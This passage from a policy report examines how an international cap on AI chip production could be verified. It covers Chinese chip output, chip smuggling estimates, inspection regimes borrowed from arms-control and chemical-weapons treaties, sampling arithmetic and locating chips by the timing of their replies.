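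In the last step, server assembly, companies mount the chips on boards and fit the boards into racks. Nvidia's current standard rack holds 72 chips. Recording each chip's serial number with its rack would link the chip to a customer and an address, the starting point for tracking after sale. But more companies in more countries assemble servers than package chips, and their equipment is fairly ordinary. Server assembly is therefore a useful check on packaging plants' reported shipments, but a bad place for the main count.

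### Chinese production

China is building a separate supply chain, and a cap would have to apply there too. Huawei designs the Ascend series, the best-known Chinese AI chips, and SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, makes dies for them. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so it prints fine layers in several passes on older deep ultraviolet machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin.

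Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 figure matches what the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship. Those chips have the capacity of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output for 2026 comes to 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's is less than 4 per cent of it, or 6 per cent at the edge of the estimate's range. This comparison is based on the chips' specifications, and Huawei's less mature software probably widens the gap in use. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that DeepSeek's researchers judged the Ascend 910C to perform 60 per cent as well as an H100.

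Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reported in September that the training version of Huawei's next chip would arrive three quarters early, though Huawei admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba and other Chinese companies also design AI chips, so China's total is higher than Huawei's.

With outputs this unequal, the parties would find it hard to agree on a cap. An equal cap of a million H100-equivalents a year would cut Nvidia's output by about 96 per cent and leave Huawei's unchanged. China would presumably refuse caps proportional to current output, because they would preserve the American lead. It also isn't obvious that Nvidia's chips would count toward the American cap. Nvidia is an American company, but TSMC makes most of its chips in Taiwan, with largely Korean memory. If chips were counted where their wafers are made,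 most of the American total would be assigned to Taiwan.

It would be awkward for Taiwan to join any treaty that China signed, but Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept inspections without joining. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

The memory check would also work badly in China at present. Epoch AI built its estimate for 2026 from the memory that Huawei could get:

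| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Lower-bandwidth memory similar to the kind in phones |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

A monitor that counted only Chinese HBM would account for 240,000 of 1.5 million chips, or 16 per cent. Half the chips use phone memory instead of HBM, and manufacturers produce so much phone memory that inspectors would probably not notice a few million missing pieces. For those chips, inspectors would have to rely on counts at SMIC and the packaging plants.

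The stockpile is a temporary problem. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, to increase its HBM wafer starts from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. On optimistic assumptions, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. A cap that barely limited Huawei in 2026 might restrict it severely by 2030, so China would have to consider its projected 2030 output before signing.

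### The TSMC dies in Huawei's chips

Many of the dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C came from TSMC rather than SMIC. US rules had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020, but in 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an earlier Ascend, the 910B, and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US government, which put Sophgo on its trade blacklist in January 2025. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

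The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* estimates that TSMC made over three million advanced dies for Chinese AI efforts, some in breach of American rules. These dies may not all have gone to Huawei. But Huawei's 910C uses two dies, so even two million would have been enough for a million chips, more than Huawei made in all of 2025.

TSMC's records had the right number of wafers but the wrong recipient. TSMC knew how many wafers it had processed and billed for them, so the balance described above would have come to zero. It had relied on what its customer said about its own identity, and that check could not detect a false answer. The physical evidence emerged only after someone bought a finished product and opened it. A register of designs might have exposed the problem earlier, if anyone had been able to compare Sophgo's order with the chip Huawei was already selling.

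The US Commerce Department responded in January 2025 with a due-diligence rule for foundries. It presumes that any logic chip made on a 16-nanometre or finer process is a restricted AI chip. The presumption can be overcome if an approved designer vouches for the chip, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. From 2027, the limits are somewhat higher for chips without HBM. The company estimates the transistor count by multiplying the area of the dies by the transistor density of the process. On Epoch AI's figures, the two dies of an Ascend 950 would have about 90 billion transistors (2 × 400 square millimetres × 113 million per square millimetre).

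This is a better test than the customer's word, because anyone who has the package can repeat the measurement. It also moves the check to packaging, where most of the savings in the illustration above came from. But under the rule, a company's statement that it has done the measuring is still enough. The rule is an export control backed by American penalties, whereas a treaty body checking a rival state would probably want its own staff in the packaging plant.

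### What a production agreement would require

The fullest proposal for monitoring chip production is Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Monitoring would start with the fabrication of logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and continue through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared data centre. If monitors could not track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips until the treaty's technical body was satisfied. A plant that closed or changed its business would stay under monitoring until the body had overseen the change.

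The draft presumes approval for sales of AI chips between parties, but requires the consent of every member of the governing council for sales of the equipment for making them. The equipment rule is stricter because a chip lasts only a few years, whereas a state that built up its own industry and then left the treaty could go on producing chips for many years. The draft also counts broken and surplus chips as working ones until the technical body has certified their destruction, which would make the scrap entry in the balance much harder to abuse.

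The optional production cap would be high enough to replace ageing chips and allow modest growth, but low enough to prevent a stockpile that would shorten breakout time. The United States and China would each have a veto on the council, so a cap would need the agreement of both. Each could also veto the technical body's decisions, which would apparently let either government keep a rival's plant closed by blocking its reopening.

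The draft leaves the methods of monitoring to an annex that nobody has written. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, go further into what the methods might be. They would have key plants register with a central body, and have firms document each transfer of components along the chain. They also rate how feasible various measures are and how long each would take to prepare:

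| Measure | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting fabs and monitoring them continuously, including stock audits, cameras and staff interviews | High | Under a year |
| Using intelligence services to look for unregistered plants | High | Under a year |
| Following the specialists who could build a secret industry | High | Under a year |
| Tracking raw materials and machine parts | Medium | 1–3 years |

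They call these estimates rough, and the estimates assume worldwide political will like that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. No treaty has yet put foreign inspectors into an advanced fab to count chips. The rating for inspections seems plausible for cameras and stock audits, but it doesn't settle whether TSMC or SMIC would let inspectors see yield data and other trade secrets.

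Few of the other proposals cover fabs in much detail. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight sets of proposals, of which six would track chip production but only three include fab inspections. Neither of the two that propose production caps includes such inspections.

Stopping production altogether would be simpler to verify. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* notes that satellite images and electricity monitoring can confirm that a fab has shut down. Scher and colleagues treat a ban on new AI chips as a fallback in case tracking fails. But under such a ban, TSMC's plants would presumably keep running to make phone processors, so inspectors would still have to check what was on the wafers.

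### Whether a state could hide a fab

These counts cover only plants that the monitor knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a plant able to make frontier AI chips is today too large and complex to build in secret. Scher and Thiergart say only that building a secret supply chain "appears very difficult". A state would need EUV machines, which a single company supplies, installs and services, and many other specialised machines. It would also need engineers, and people might notice that they had left their old jobs.

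The nearest thing to a test of Koopmanschap and Barten's claim is China's effort to build its own advanced lithography machine. Newser's *China Is Working on a 'Manhattan Project' for Chips*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, reports that the engineers work in isolated teams with restricted phone access and that some sleep on site. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Satellite images had shown several large new Huawei facilities in Shenzhen, so China may have managed to hide what people were doing but not the buildings. Even a major power still had no chips from the machine after years of effort, which supports the claim for now, though it may not hold far beyond 2030.

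A state that wanted to cheat would not need the latest process, however. Older ones have produced useful AI chips:

| Process | Chip | Capacity compared with an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | Nvidia A100 (2020) | 0.32 |
| 12 nm | Nvidia V100 (2017) | 0.13 |
| 28 nm | Google's first TPU (2015) | 0.05, and only for running models |

TSMC made all three without EUV machines. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on V100s. Suppose a hidden 12-nanometre line processed 1,000 wafers a month, with 60 dies on each and a yield of 70 per cent. In a year it would make 504,000 chips like the V100, equal to about 64,000 H100s, or 0.3 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2026. That would hardly change the balance between two large powers, but it would be enough for almost 4,000 clusters of the size at which the draft treaty starts monitoring. The chips would be easier to find in use than in production,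 because a V100 draws about 300 watts and half a million of them would need 150 megawatts, excluding cooling.

The state might not have to hide a building either. Plants that use these older processes make chips for cars, phones and household appliances, and they far outnumber the facilities that Scher and Thiergart count for cutting-edge AI chips, of which there are fewer than 20. A known fab could switch a small part of its output to AI chips while nobody was counting the chips made there. The draft treaty defines "advanced" chips as those made at 28 nanometres or better, which is broad enough to include such plants. But it requires monitoring only at plants that are or might be making AI chips, and someone would have to decide which plants those are. Inspectors could look for unusually large dies and for deliveries of HBM, though a designer can do without HBM, as with the Ascend 950PR.

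Koopmanschap and Barten accept that covert fabs will become feasible as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls. They think this matters less than it seems, because a fab would be bigger and easier to find than the small data centres using its chips, so the search for data centres would fail first. If so, monitors would have to rely more on detecting illicit production at fabs, including older plants that now make chips for washing machines.

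## On-site inspection, sampling and the protection of secrets

Inspectors need a right to enter a fab to compare its declared output with the chips and rejects stored there. Treaties that grant such a right usually limit how often inspectors may visit and let the host keep some things out of sight.

### Kinds of inspection and their quotas

Baseline inspections test a party's first declaration soon after the treaty starts. Routine inspections continue at declared sites for as long as the treaty lasts. Many of these are also short-notice inspections, where the team names the site only hours before it arrives, so the host has little time to move anything. Challenge inspections can take place at undeclared sites that another party suspects. Resident inspectors, like those at Votkinsk, fall outside these categories.

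A quota is the number of inspections a state must accept in a given period. The CFE treaty's *Protocol on Inspection* (1990) set quotas as a percentage of each state's "objects of verification", which were mostly regiments, air wings and storage depots. The last column below applies the percentages to an imaginary state with 400 objects.

| Period | Quota | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | 20 per cent | 80 |
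| Next three years, while parties destroyed surplus weapons | 10 per cent a year | 40 a year |
| Following 120 days | 20 per cent | 80 |
| Every year after that | 15 per cent | 60 a year |

The quotas were highest when the parties had a complete set of new figures to check. Challenge inspections counted towards the same total and, in the later years, could make up at most 23 per cent of it, or 13 of the 60. No party could use more than half of another's yearly quota. A party could not inspect a member of its own group of states more than five times a year, so allies could not easily fill each other's quotas with friendly visits.

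A party gave 36 hours' notice of an inspection, but its team named the site only after landing. The team then normally had nine hours to reach it. Up to nine inspectors could stay for 48 hours, with cameras, binoculars and tape measures. If they found fewer tanks than the host had declared, the host had to tell them where the others were. If more than 15 per cent were missing, the team could inspect that location next. According to Watson (2020), there were more than 5,000 inspections under the treaty.

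New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, up to ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places that held only non-deployed ones. The first START treaty had allowed 28, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, but one base inspection under New START covered what had previously taken two. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation said that inspectors had 35 sites to cover instead of 70, and quoted Admiral Mullen, then America's most senior officer, as saying there were almost twice as many inspections per facility. His claim holds only if each of the ten base inspections counts as two. If each counts as one, annual inspections per site rose from 0.40 to 0.51, or by about a quarter.

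Both sides used most of their New START inspection allowance while relations were tolerable. By October of the treaty's second year, the United States had made 14 inspections and Russia 12, according to a State Department table, *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. The two sides agreed to stop inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia formally suspended them in 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the United States had not replied to a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits informally.

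The Chemical Weapons Convention protects companies from frequent visits. Under the American rules published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021), most kinds of declared plant site can receive at most two inspections a year, and the whole country at most 20 a year at plants that make Schedule 3 or unscheduled organic chemicals. Before the pandemic, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) made about 240 industry inspections a year worldwide. With some 5,000 sites open to inspection, an average site could expect a visit about once in 20 years, compared with once in seven years for a CFE regiment and once in two for a New START site. The IAEA visits far more often, carrying out about 3,000 verification activities a year at some 1,300 facilities according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, which suits its aim of detecting missing material within months.

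### A chemical inspection from notice to report

The UK government's guide for firms, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), describes each stage of an inspection. At a plant that uses a Schedule 2 chemical such as thiodiglycol, the inspection begins with 48 hours' notice, and British officials telephone the company at once. The OPCW chooses the site using an algorithm that weighs the risk it poses and the date of its last inspection.

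Two to four inspectors fly to a designated airport, where officials check their passports, their written mandate and their sealed bags of equipment. Because the inspectors know little about the plant beyond its declaration, its managers brief them for up to three hours when they arrive. The inspectors then check that the declaration is accurate, that nobody is diverting the declared chemicals to weapons, and that the plant is not making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous group.

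The inspectors then walk round the production lines, control rooms, warehouses, waste treatment works and any disused plants. They may also ask to see the first-aid room and the fire station, where unusual medicines or safety equipment could point to an undeclared chemical. They do not operate any equipment themselves.

Most of the remaining work is checking records. For up to three past years, the inspectors compare what the plant bought and made with what it used, sold and threw away, as a monitor would do for chips in a packaging plant. Occasionally they ask for chemical samples, which the company's staff take while the inspectors watch. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the Bureau of Industry and Security allows such samples to be tested only for undeclared scheduled chemicals. A full analysis could reveal a product's formula. The US Senate went further in 1997, when it approved the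 convention on condition that no sample leave the country.

The company can protect its other secrets through managed access, rules that let it hide unrelated matters while still answering the inspectors' question. Staff may remove papers, log off computers, cover equipment or admit only some of the team to a room. They may also offer "random selective access", which lets the inspectors pick one building or filing cabinet out of many. The UK government advises firms to use these measures sparingly because routine use arouses suspicion. A firm that hides something still has to show that it complies.

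Host states under the CFE Treaty had a similar duty. They could cover a piece of equipment or close a building, but then had to declare whether it held any tanks or other weapons limited by the treaty, and how many. If it did, they had to satisfy the inspectors that there were no more than declared.

The inspectors may spend up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant and another 24 writing a draft report. The company reads the draft and can ask for corrections. Before the team leaves, officials check that it has erased its hard drives. The final report usually follows within two weeks.

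Small errors are common, and the OPCW grades problems by severity. A wrong address leads to a request to correct the next declaration, while an undeclared production unit is an "issue requiring further attention". The most serious grade, which is very rare, is an "uncertainty", meaning the inspectors could not reconcile the records or did not get enough access to rule out Schedule 1 production. In Britain, a firm that causes an uncertainty by keeping poor records or obstructing the inspectors can face prosecution.

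None of these grades is a finding that a state has broken the convention. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) explains that inspectors establish facts and leave the judgement to political bodies, above all the OPCW's Executive Council, whose members are governments. Trapp, who advised on the negotiations, recalls that some negotiators expected the Council to decide who was complying, while others wanted each state to decide for itself. The convention's text did not fully settle this disagreement.

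### Challenge inspections

Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory. The inspected state gets 12 hours' notice before the team lands, and the inspection can last 84 hours. The state cannot refuse, but it can use managed access, and it has up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to let the inspectors past the site's perimeter. In the meantime, inspectors may watch the exits and check departing vehicles. At a data centre, this delay would give the operator time to alter software and logs, but removing thousands of chips unseen would be hard.

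The convention makes such an inspection hard to block, because the Executive Council can stop one only if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote against it. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, by contrast, at least 30 of 51 council members would have to vote in favour. The CFE treaty was weaker still, because a state could refuse a challenge inspection within two hours if it gave "all reasonable assurance" that the area contained no limited weapons.

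Despite these strong rules, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Britain and some other parties have held only practice inspections. In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations, which Iran denied, but did not request an inspection. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, considered a request after the gas attack on Douma in April 2018, which killed 43 people. The Arms Control Association (2021) was still urging states to set a precedent by requesting one.

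Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to use the procedure when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. Under the voting rule, Russia would have needed 30 other votes to stop an inspection of Syria, but it could block action in the UN Security Council afterwards. An accuser would therefore have faced a confrontation with little prospect of a penalty for Syria. According to Trapp, disputes over Syria had already polarised the Executive Council. The OPCW also had a fact-finding mission for Syria, which could collect evidence without any state making a formal request against Syria.

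Other risks probably deter accusers too. The choice of site may reveal how the accuser learned about it. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the host has moved the evidence, a guilty host can claim to have been cleared. A government that sends inspectors to a rival's laboratory can also expect a request to visit one of its own.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that an AI treaty trigger challenge inspections automatically when monitoring shows an anomaly in computing activity, so that no party has to accuse another. The parties would have to agree on what counts as an anomaly, which would be a new political obstacle. A trigger sensitive enough to catch careful cheats would also send inspectors to many innocent data centres. Inspectors would still need the host government to let them in.

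### How many items to check

Inspectors rarely have time to look at everything, so they check a random sample. If d of N items are false and the inspectors check n of them, then

> chance of finding at least one false item = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain no false item. For a data centre with 1,000 server racks, the formula gives the following results:

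| Misdeclared racks | Chance of finding one with 45 checks | Checks needed for a 90 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 per cent | 22 |
| 50 | 91 per cent | 44 |
| 10 | 37 per cent | 205 |
| 5 | 21 per cent | 369 |
| 1 | 4.5 per cent | 900 |

With a single misdeclared rack, the formula reduces to n/N, so a 90 per cent chance of finding it requires checking 90 per cent of the racks. Large frauds take far fewer checks to detect than small ones. The total number of racks makes little difference if the false share stays the same. In a stock of 100,000 racks with 5,000 false ones, 45 checks still give a 90 per cent chance of detection. If only 50 of the 100,000 are false, the same 45 checks give a chance of about 2 per cent.

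A few dozen random checks across the whole stock are enough if the parties only want to stop a rival from exceeding a national cap by 5 per cent, but sampling is nearly useless for finding small clusters. A single misdeclared Nvidia rack, with its 72 chips, exceeds the draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 16 H100s. Repeated visits help somewhat. Twelve monthly inspections with 45 new random checks each would find a single false rack 42 per cent of the time, if the rack stayed in place all year.

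The formula also assumes that the inspectors recognise every false item they check. If they miss one in five, the chance of detection falls from 91 per cent to about 84 per cent. The formula further assumes that every rack is equally likely to be selected, which quotas can prevent. If inspectors may visit only ten of a country's 100 data centres in a year and all the false racks are in one of them, the chance of finding any is at most 10 per cent, however thoroughly they search. Racks in an undeclared building have no chance of selection.

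Sampling also picks up honest mistakes. If an operator accidentally mislabelled ten of its 1,000 racks, inspectors would find a discrepancy 37 per cent of the time. A chip treaty would therefore need something like the OPCW's grades to distinguish a wrong label from a missing rack.

### Three inspections or seven

The formula does not determine the inspection quota, and the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over the number when they tried to ban nuclear tests. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three on-site inspections a year in early 1963, while the United States wanted seven, having earlier asked for as many as 20. The inspectors would have investigated tremors that seismometers could not identify as either earthquakes or underground explosions.

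No seismologist had calculated either figure, three inspections or seven. Suppose there were 100 doubtful tremors in a year and one was a test. Three randomly chosen inspections would have a 3 per cent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 7 per cent chance. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but the arithmetic doesn't show that three inspections were too few and seven were enough. In Daley's account, each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and both governments knew that inspectors might also spy.

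The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and they never reached a comprehensive ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which would have required inspections. Negotiators on AI chips could narrow their treaty in a similar way, for instance by capping only chips from the few plants that both sides can already watch.

### What inspectors would see in fabs and data centres

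*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes what inspectors might check. In a data centre, they would compare the chips' identifiers with the declared inventory, add up the computing power, look for signs of tampering, and read activity logs and records of training runs. In a fab, they could measure the floor area, count the lithography machines, and check a sample of half-made chips for any control features the parties had agreed on. No treaty inspector has yet carried out these proposals.

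To verify a production cap, inspectors would need to confirm that installed chips match the factories' reports by reading serial numbers and checking that the chips are genuine. They would not need logs and training records, which show how an owner uses the chips and matter only under a limit on use. By leaving these records out of inspections, the parties could spare operators from exposing their customers' data, training methods and models.

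An inspector who entered a data centre only to count racks would still see how the operator connects and cools its machines, and perhaps which parts of the building a military or intelligence customer rents. Managed access could hide some of this. Inspectors could choose racks by number from a list, and the operator's staff could open those racks, cover the rest and turn off the screens.

Some older inspection rules would not work for AI chips, because chips are much smaller than tanks. CFE hosts could keep inspectors out of rooms with no door wider than two metres, and could leave any container closed if one of its dimensions was less than two metres, because no tank could be inside. A server with eight AI chips is about the size of a large suitcase, so a size limit based on the same reasoning would exempt hardly any room in a data centre. Inspectors might skip rooms without enough power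 and cooling to run the chips, but those rooms could still store chips that count towards a production cap.

Inspectors may need to know a fab's yield, which is a trade secret because competitors could infer a good deal about the plant's costs from it. The host can't withhold the yield and still let inspectors reconcile the plant's inputs with its output. An international inspectorate could keep the yield confidential and tell governments only whether the figures were consistent. Alternatively, the parties could rely on counts at the packaging plant. In either case, the host would care who the inspectors were. Under the CFE treaty, a party could strike any individual off another party's list of inspectors, and the other party had no right to object.

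Wasil and colleagues suggest limiting access in a similar way, so that inspectors could confirm that no forbidden training was happening without learning what the chips were being used for. They also point to the IAEA's numbered seals. If inspectors sealed a rack after counting its chips, they could check it later without looking inside. These measures make cheating harder but do not rule it out, and Wasil and colleagues warn that an operator could hide hardware or falsify logs.

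A more ambitious scheme would replace some human inspectors with machines. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose installing special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre, checked by both sides, to analyse evidence about the computations while keeping the underlying data secret. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could within five years if they worked on it seriously. They expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after such an effort. They also advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors can count chips without entering a military base.

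Their scheme covers how computations are carried out, which a production cap doesn't restrict, so it would matter more if the parties also limited use. Daley doubts that better technology will simply ease the conflict between assurance and secrecy, because the AI tools that help inspectors detect violations can also extract unrelated secrets from the same evidence. The CFE protocol allowed inspectors to carry still cameras with 35-millimetre or instant film, but a modern host might worry about what software could infer from a few hundred sharp photographs of its racks.

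### Who would do the inspecting

Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed treaties from 1959 to 2015 containing 99 compliance mechanisms. Who carried out the inspections depended largely on the number of parties. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4 per cent of the time, about ten times the bilateral rate. Dozens of states cannot easily arrange visits to one another, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

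One proposal is that a multilateral AI treaty should have its own inspectorate, with institutions modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services would come first, and inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely and others when something looked wrong. The data support this proposal only in part, since they show what states agreed to in existing treaties and not how well it worked. A chip cap would also fall between bilateral and multilateral treaties, because the United States and China would want to check each other but many of the plants are in Taiwan and South Korea.

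Staffing could be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of an IAEA or OPCW inspector at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior machine-learning engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They say the OPCW already loses experienced staff because it limits service to seven years. The pay gap would matter most if inspectors had to judge whether a training run was dangerous. A treaty body would need auditors and semiconductor engineers to count wafers and read serial numbers, and they would probably cost less.

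They also warn that AI capabilities move on every six to 24 months, whereas chemical weapons have changed so little that the chemical convention's inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work. Serial numbers would not go out of date that quickly, but a sampling plan based on racks of 72 chips would need revising if the next racks held several hundred. The parties would have to decide in advance whether inspectors could make such changes themselves or had to wait for both governments to agree.

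## Tracking finished chips and finding undeclared ones

Counts at packaging plants can show how many AI chips a state has built since a treaty began, but not where those chips are a year later or how many the state already had. Both gaps weaken a production cap. An unregistered chip in a data centre may come from a hidden production line, or it may be an old chip that nobody declared, as its owner will presumably claim.

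No treaty body has tracked AI chips, so the closest test is the enforcement of US export controls. The US has tried since 2022 to keep the most advanced chips out of China, but people have continued to smuggle them in.

### Chips smuggled into China

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) quotes an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but does not name its source. The figure probably comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a central estimate of 466,000 chips and a 90 per cent range from 211,000 to 1.09 million. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had a similar figure of 452,000, but in H100-equivalents. His estimate in chips was 378,000.

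Many of the smuggled chips were more powerful than an H100, so Epoch's estimate rises to about 660,000 H100-equivalents when expressed as computing capacity, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways and blended the results. The first method starts with chips that left legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, 130,000 of them in two cases. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company, though the indictment explicitly claims only that $510 million worth reached China. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's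 sites, and nobody has publicly accounted for the other 50,000.

Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations, so Epoch discounted them. It then scaled up the result to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about 25 per cent of smuggling had been detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considered anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. This assumption matters more than any other on this side of the model. At 10 per cent, the same cases would imply eight times as much smuggling as at 80 per cent.

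The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China, where selling these chips is legal, by the number of chips each sells in a year. There were between about 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, and each could sell 200 or 12,000 chips a year. The method then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer.

The two methods gave central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both methods used some of the same press reports. The second method also follows an earlier model by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). For 2024 alone, CNAS (2025) estimated about 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

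Trade statistics provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Honest trade also produces mismatches, as it does with chemicals, but late shipments can't easily explain a sixfold difference. A treaty body could make the same comparison every year.

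C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. Nvidia's suppliers had counted all these chips correctly when they made them. Tracking failed later, as the chips passed from server manufacturers to distributors and resellers.

A treaty could make tracking easier or harder. China has no duty to enforce American export law, whereas a treaty could require its parties to report their imports and admit inspectors. But the known smugglers are private firms and individuals, while under a treaty the suspect might be a government, which runs its own customs service and has far more money.

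### Locating a chip by timing its reply

Location verification is a way to check where a chip is after its sale. The version that researchers favour measures how long a chip takes to answer a message, and works as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret cryptographic key and registers the chip's identity.
2. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
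3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and records the time since it sent the number.
5. The server calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be, since no signal travels faster than light.

> maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose a company has declared a chip in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark in nearby Singapore gets the chip's reply after 4 milliseconds. The signal has to travel there and back, so the chip can be at most 300 × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometres from Singapore. A reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres away, would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip is not in Hainan or mainland China. The true distance is probably well under 400 kilometres, because signals in optical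 fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and the chip takes time to sign its reply.

If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the limit rises to 6,000 kilometres, which covers nearly all of China. But a slow network can also delay a reply, so the chip may still be in Johor. Only a fast reply proves that a chip is near the landmark. Replies to several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. In tests of this approach on other kinds of computer, the typical error was less than 100 kilometres.

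That is accurate enough for export controls, where the main question is which country a chip is in. A treaty register would also list the chip's data centre. The server could place a chip within a kilometre of a landmark only if the reply arrived in less than seven millionths of a second, and ordinary network equipment adds far more delay. The method could therefore show that a chip had left Malaysia, but it could not detect a move across Johor to an undeclared building, so inspectors would still have to check the racks.

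Location checks would reveal little about a company's work, and less than an inspector would see by walking through the data centre. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the checks, says the software would confirm a chip's approximate region without showing what models it trains or what data it processes.

But a chip can respond only when it is running and connected. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warns that the method gives little information about chips in transit or in warehouses. Those chips would still count towards a production cap. Militaries might also refuse to connect the chips in their data centres to an outside server. If 1 per cent of 20 million chips failed to respond, inspectors would have to account for 200,000, almost as many as the low end of Epoch's estimate of all chips smuggled over two years. Most of the unresponsive chips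 would probably be broken, unsold or switched off.

Physics sets a firm limit on how far away the chip can be, but the signature is only as reliable as the chip's security. A treaty would also need Chinese manufacturers to build in a compatible function. Both sides would have to trust the landmark servers, but a government has little reason to accept data from a rival's server as evidence that a chip is missing.

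### What CSET found

*Tracking AI Chips*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in September 2026, compared five kinds of method for locating exported chips: inspecting them on site, having owners mail them in, inspecting them by video, using inventory software, and locating them electronically. The electronic methods included satellite positioning, analysis of network connections, and timing of chips' replies. To meet the report's criteria, a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

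Only timed replies and on-site inspections met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier paper from the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), timing is much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to falsify.

CSET's researchers compared costs by simulating more than ten million scenarios with different assumptions. Tavenner reports that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. Timed replies also scale better, because checking each of 20 million chips once a day would require only about 230 checks a second, whereas inspectors would have to visit more sites as the number of data centres grew. The simulation results may not hold, though, if smugglers behave differently from how the researchers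 assumed.

CSET called the cost of such a system "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS was more optimistic and expected a software-only scheme to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, a tiny amount compared with the price of the chips.

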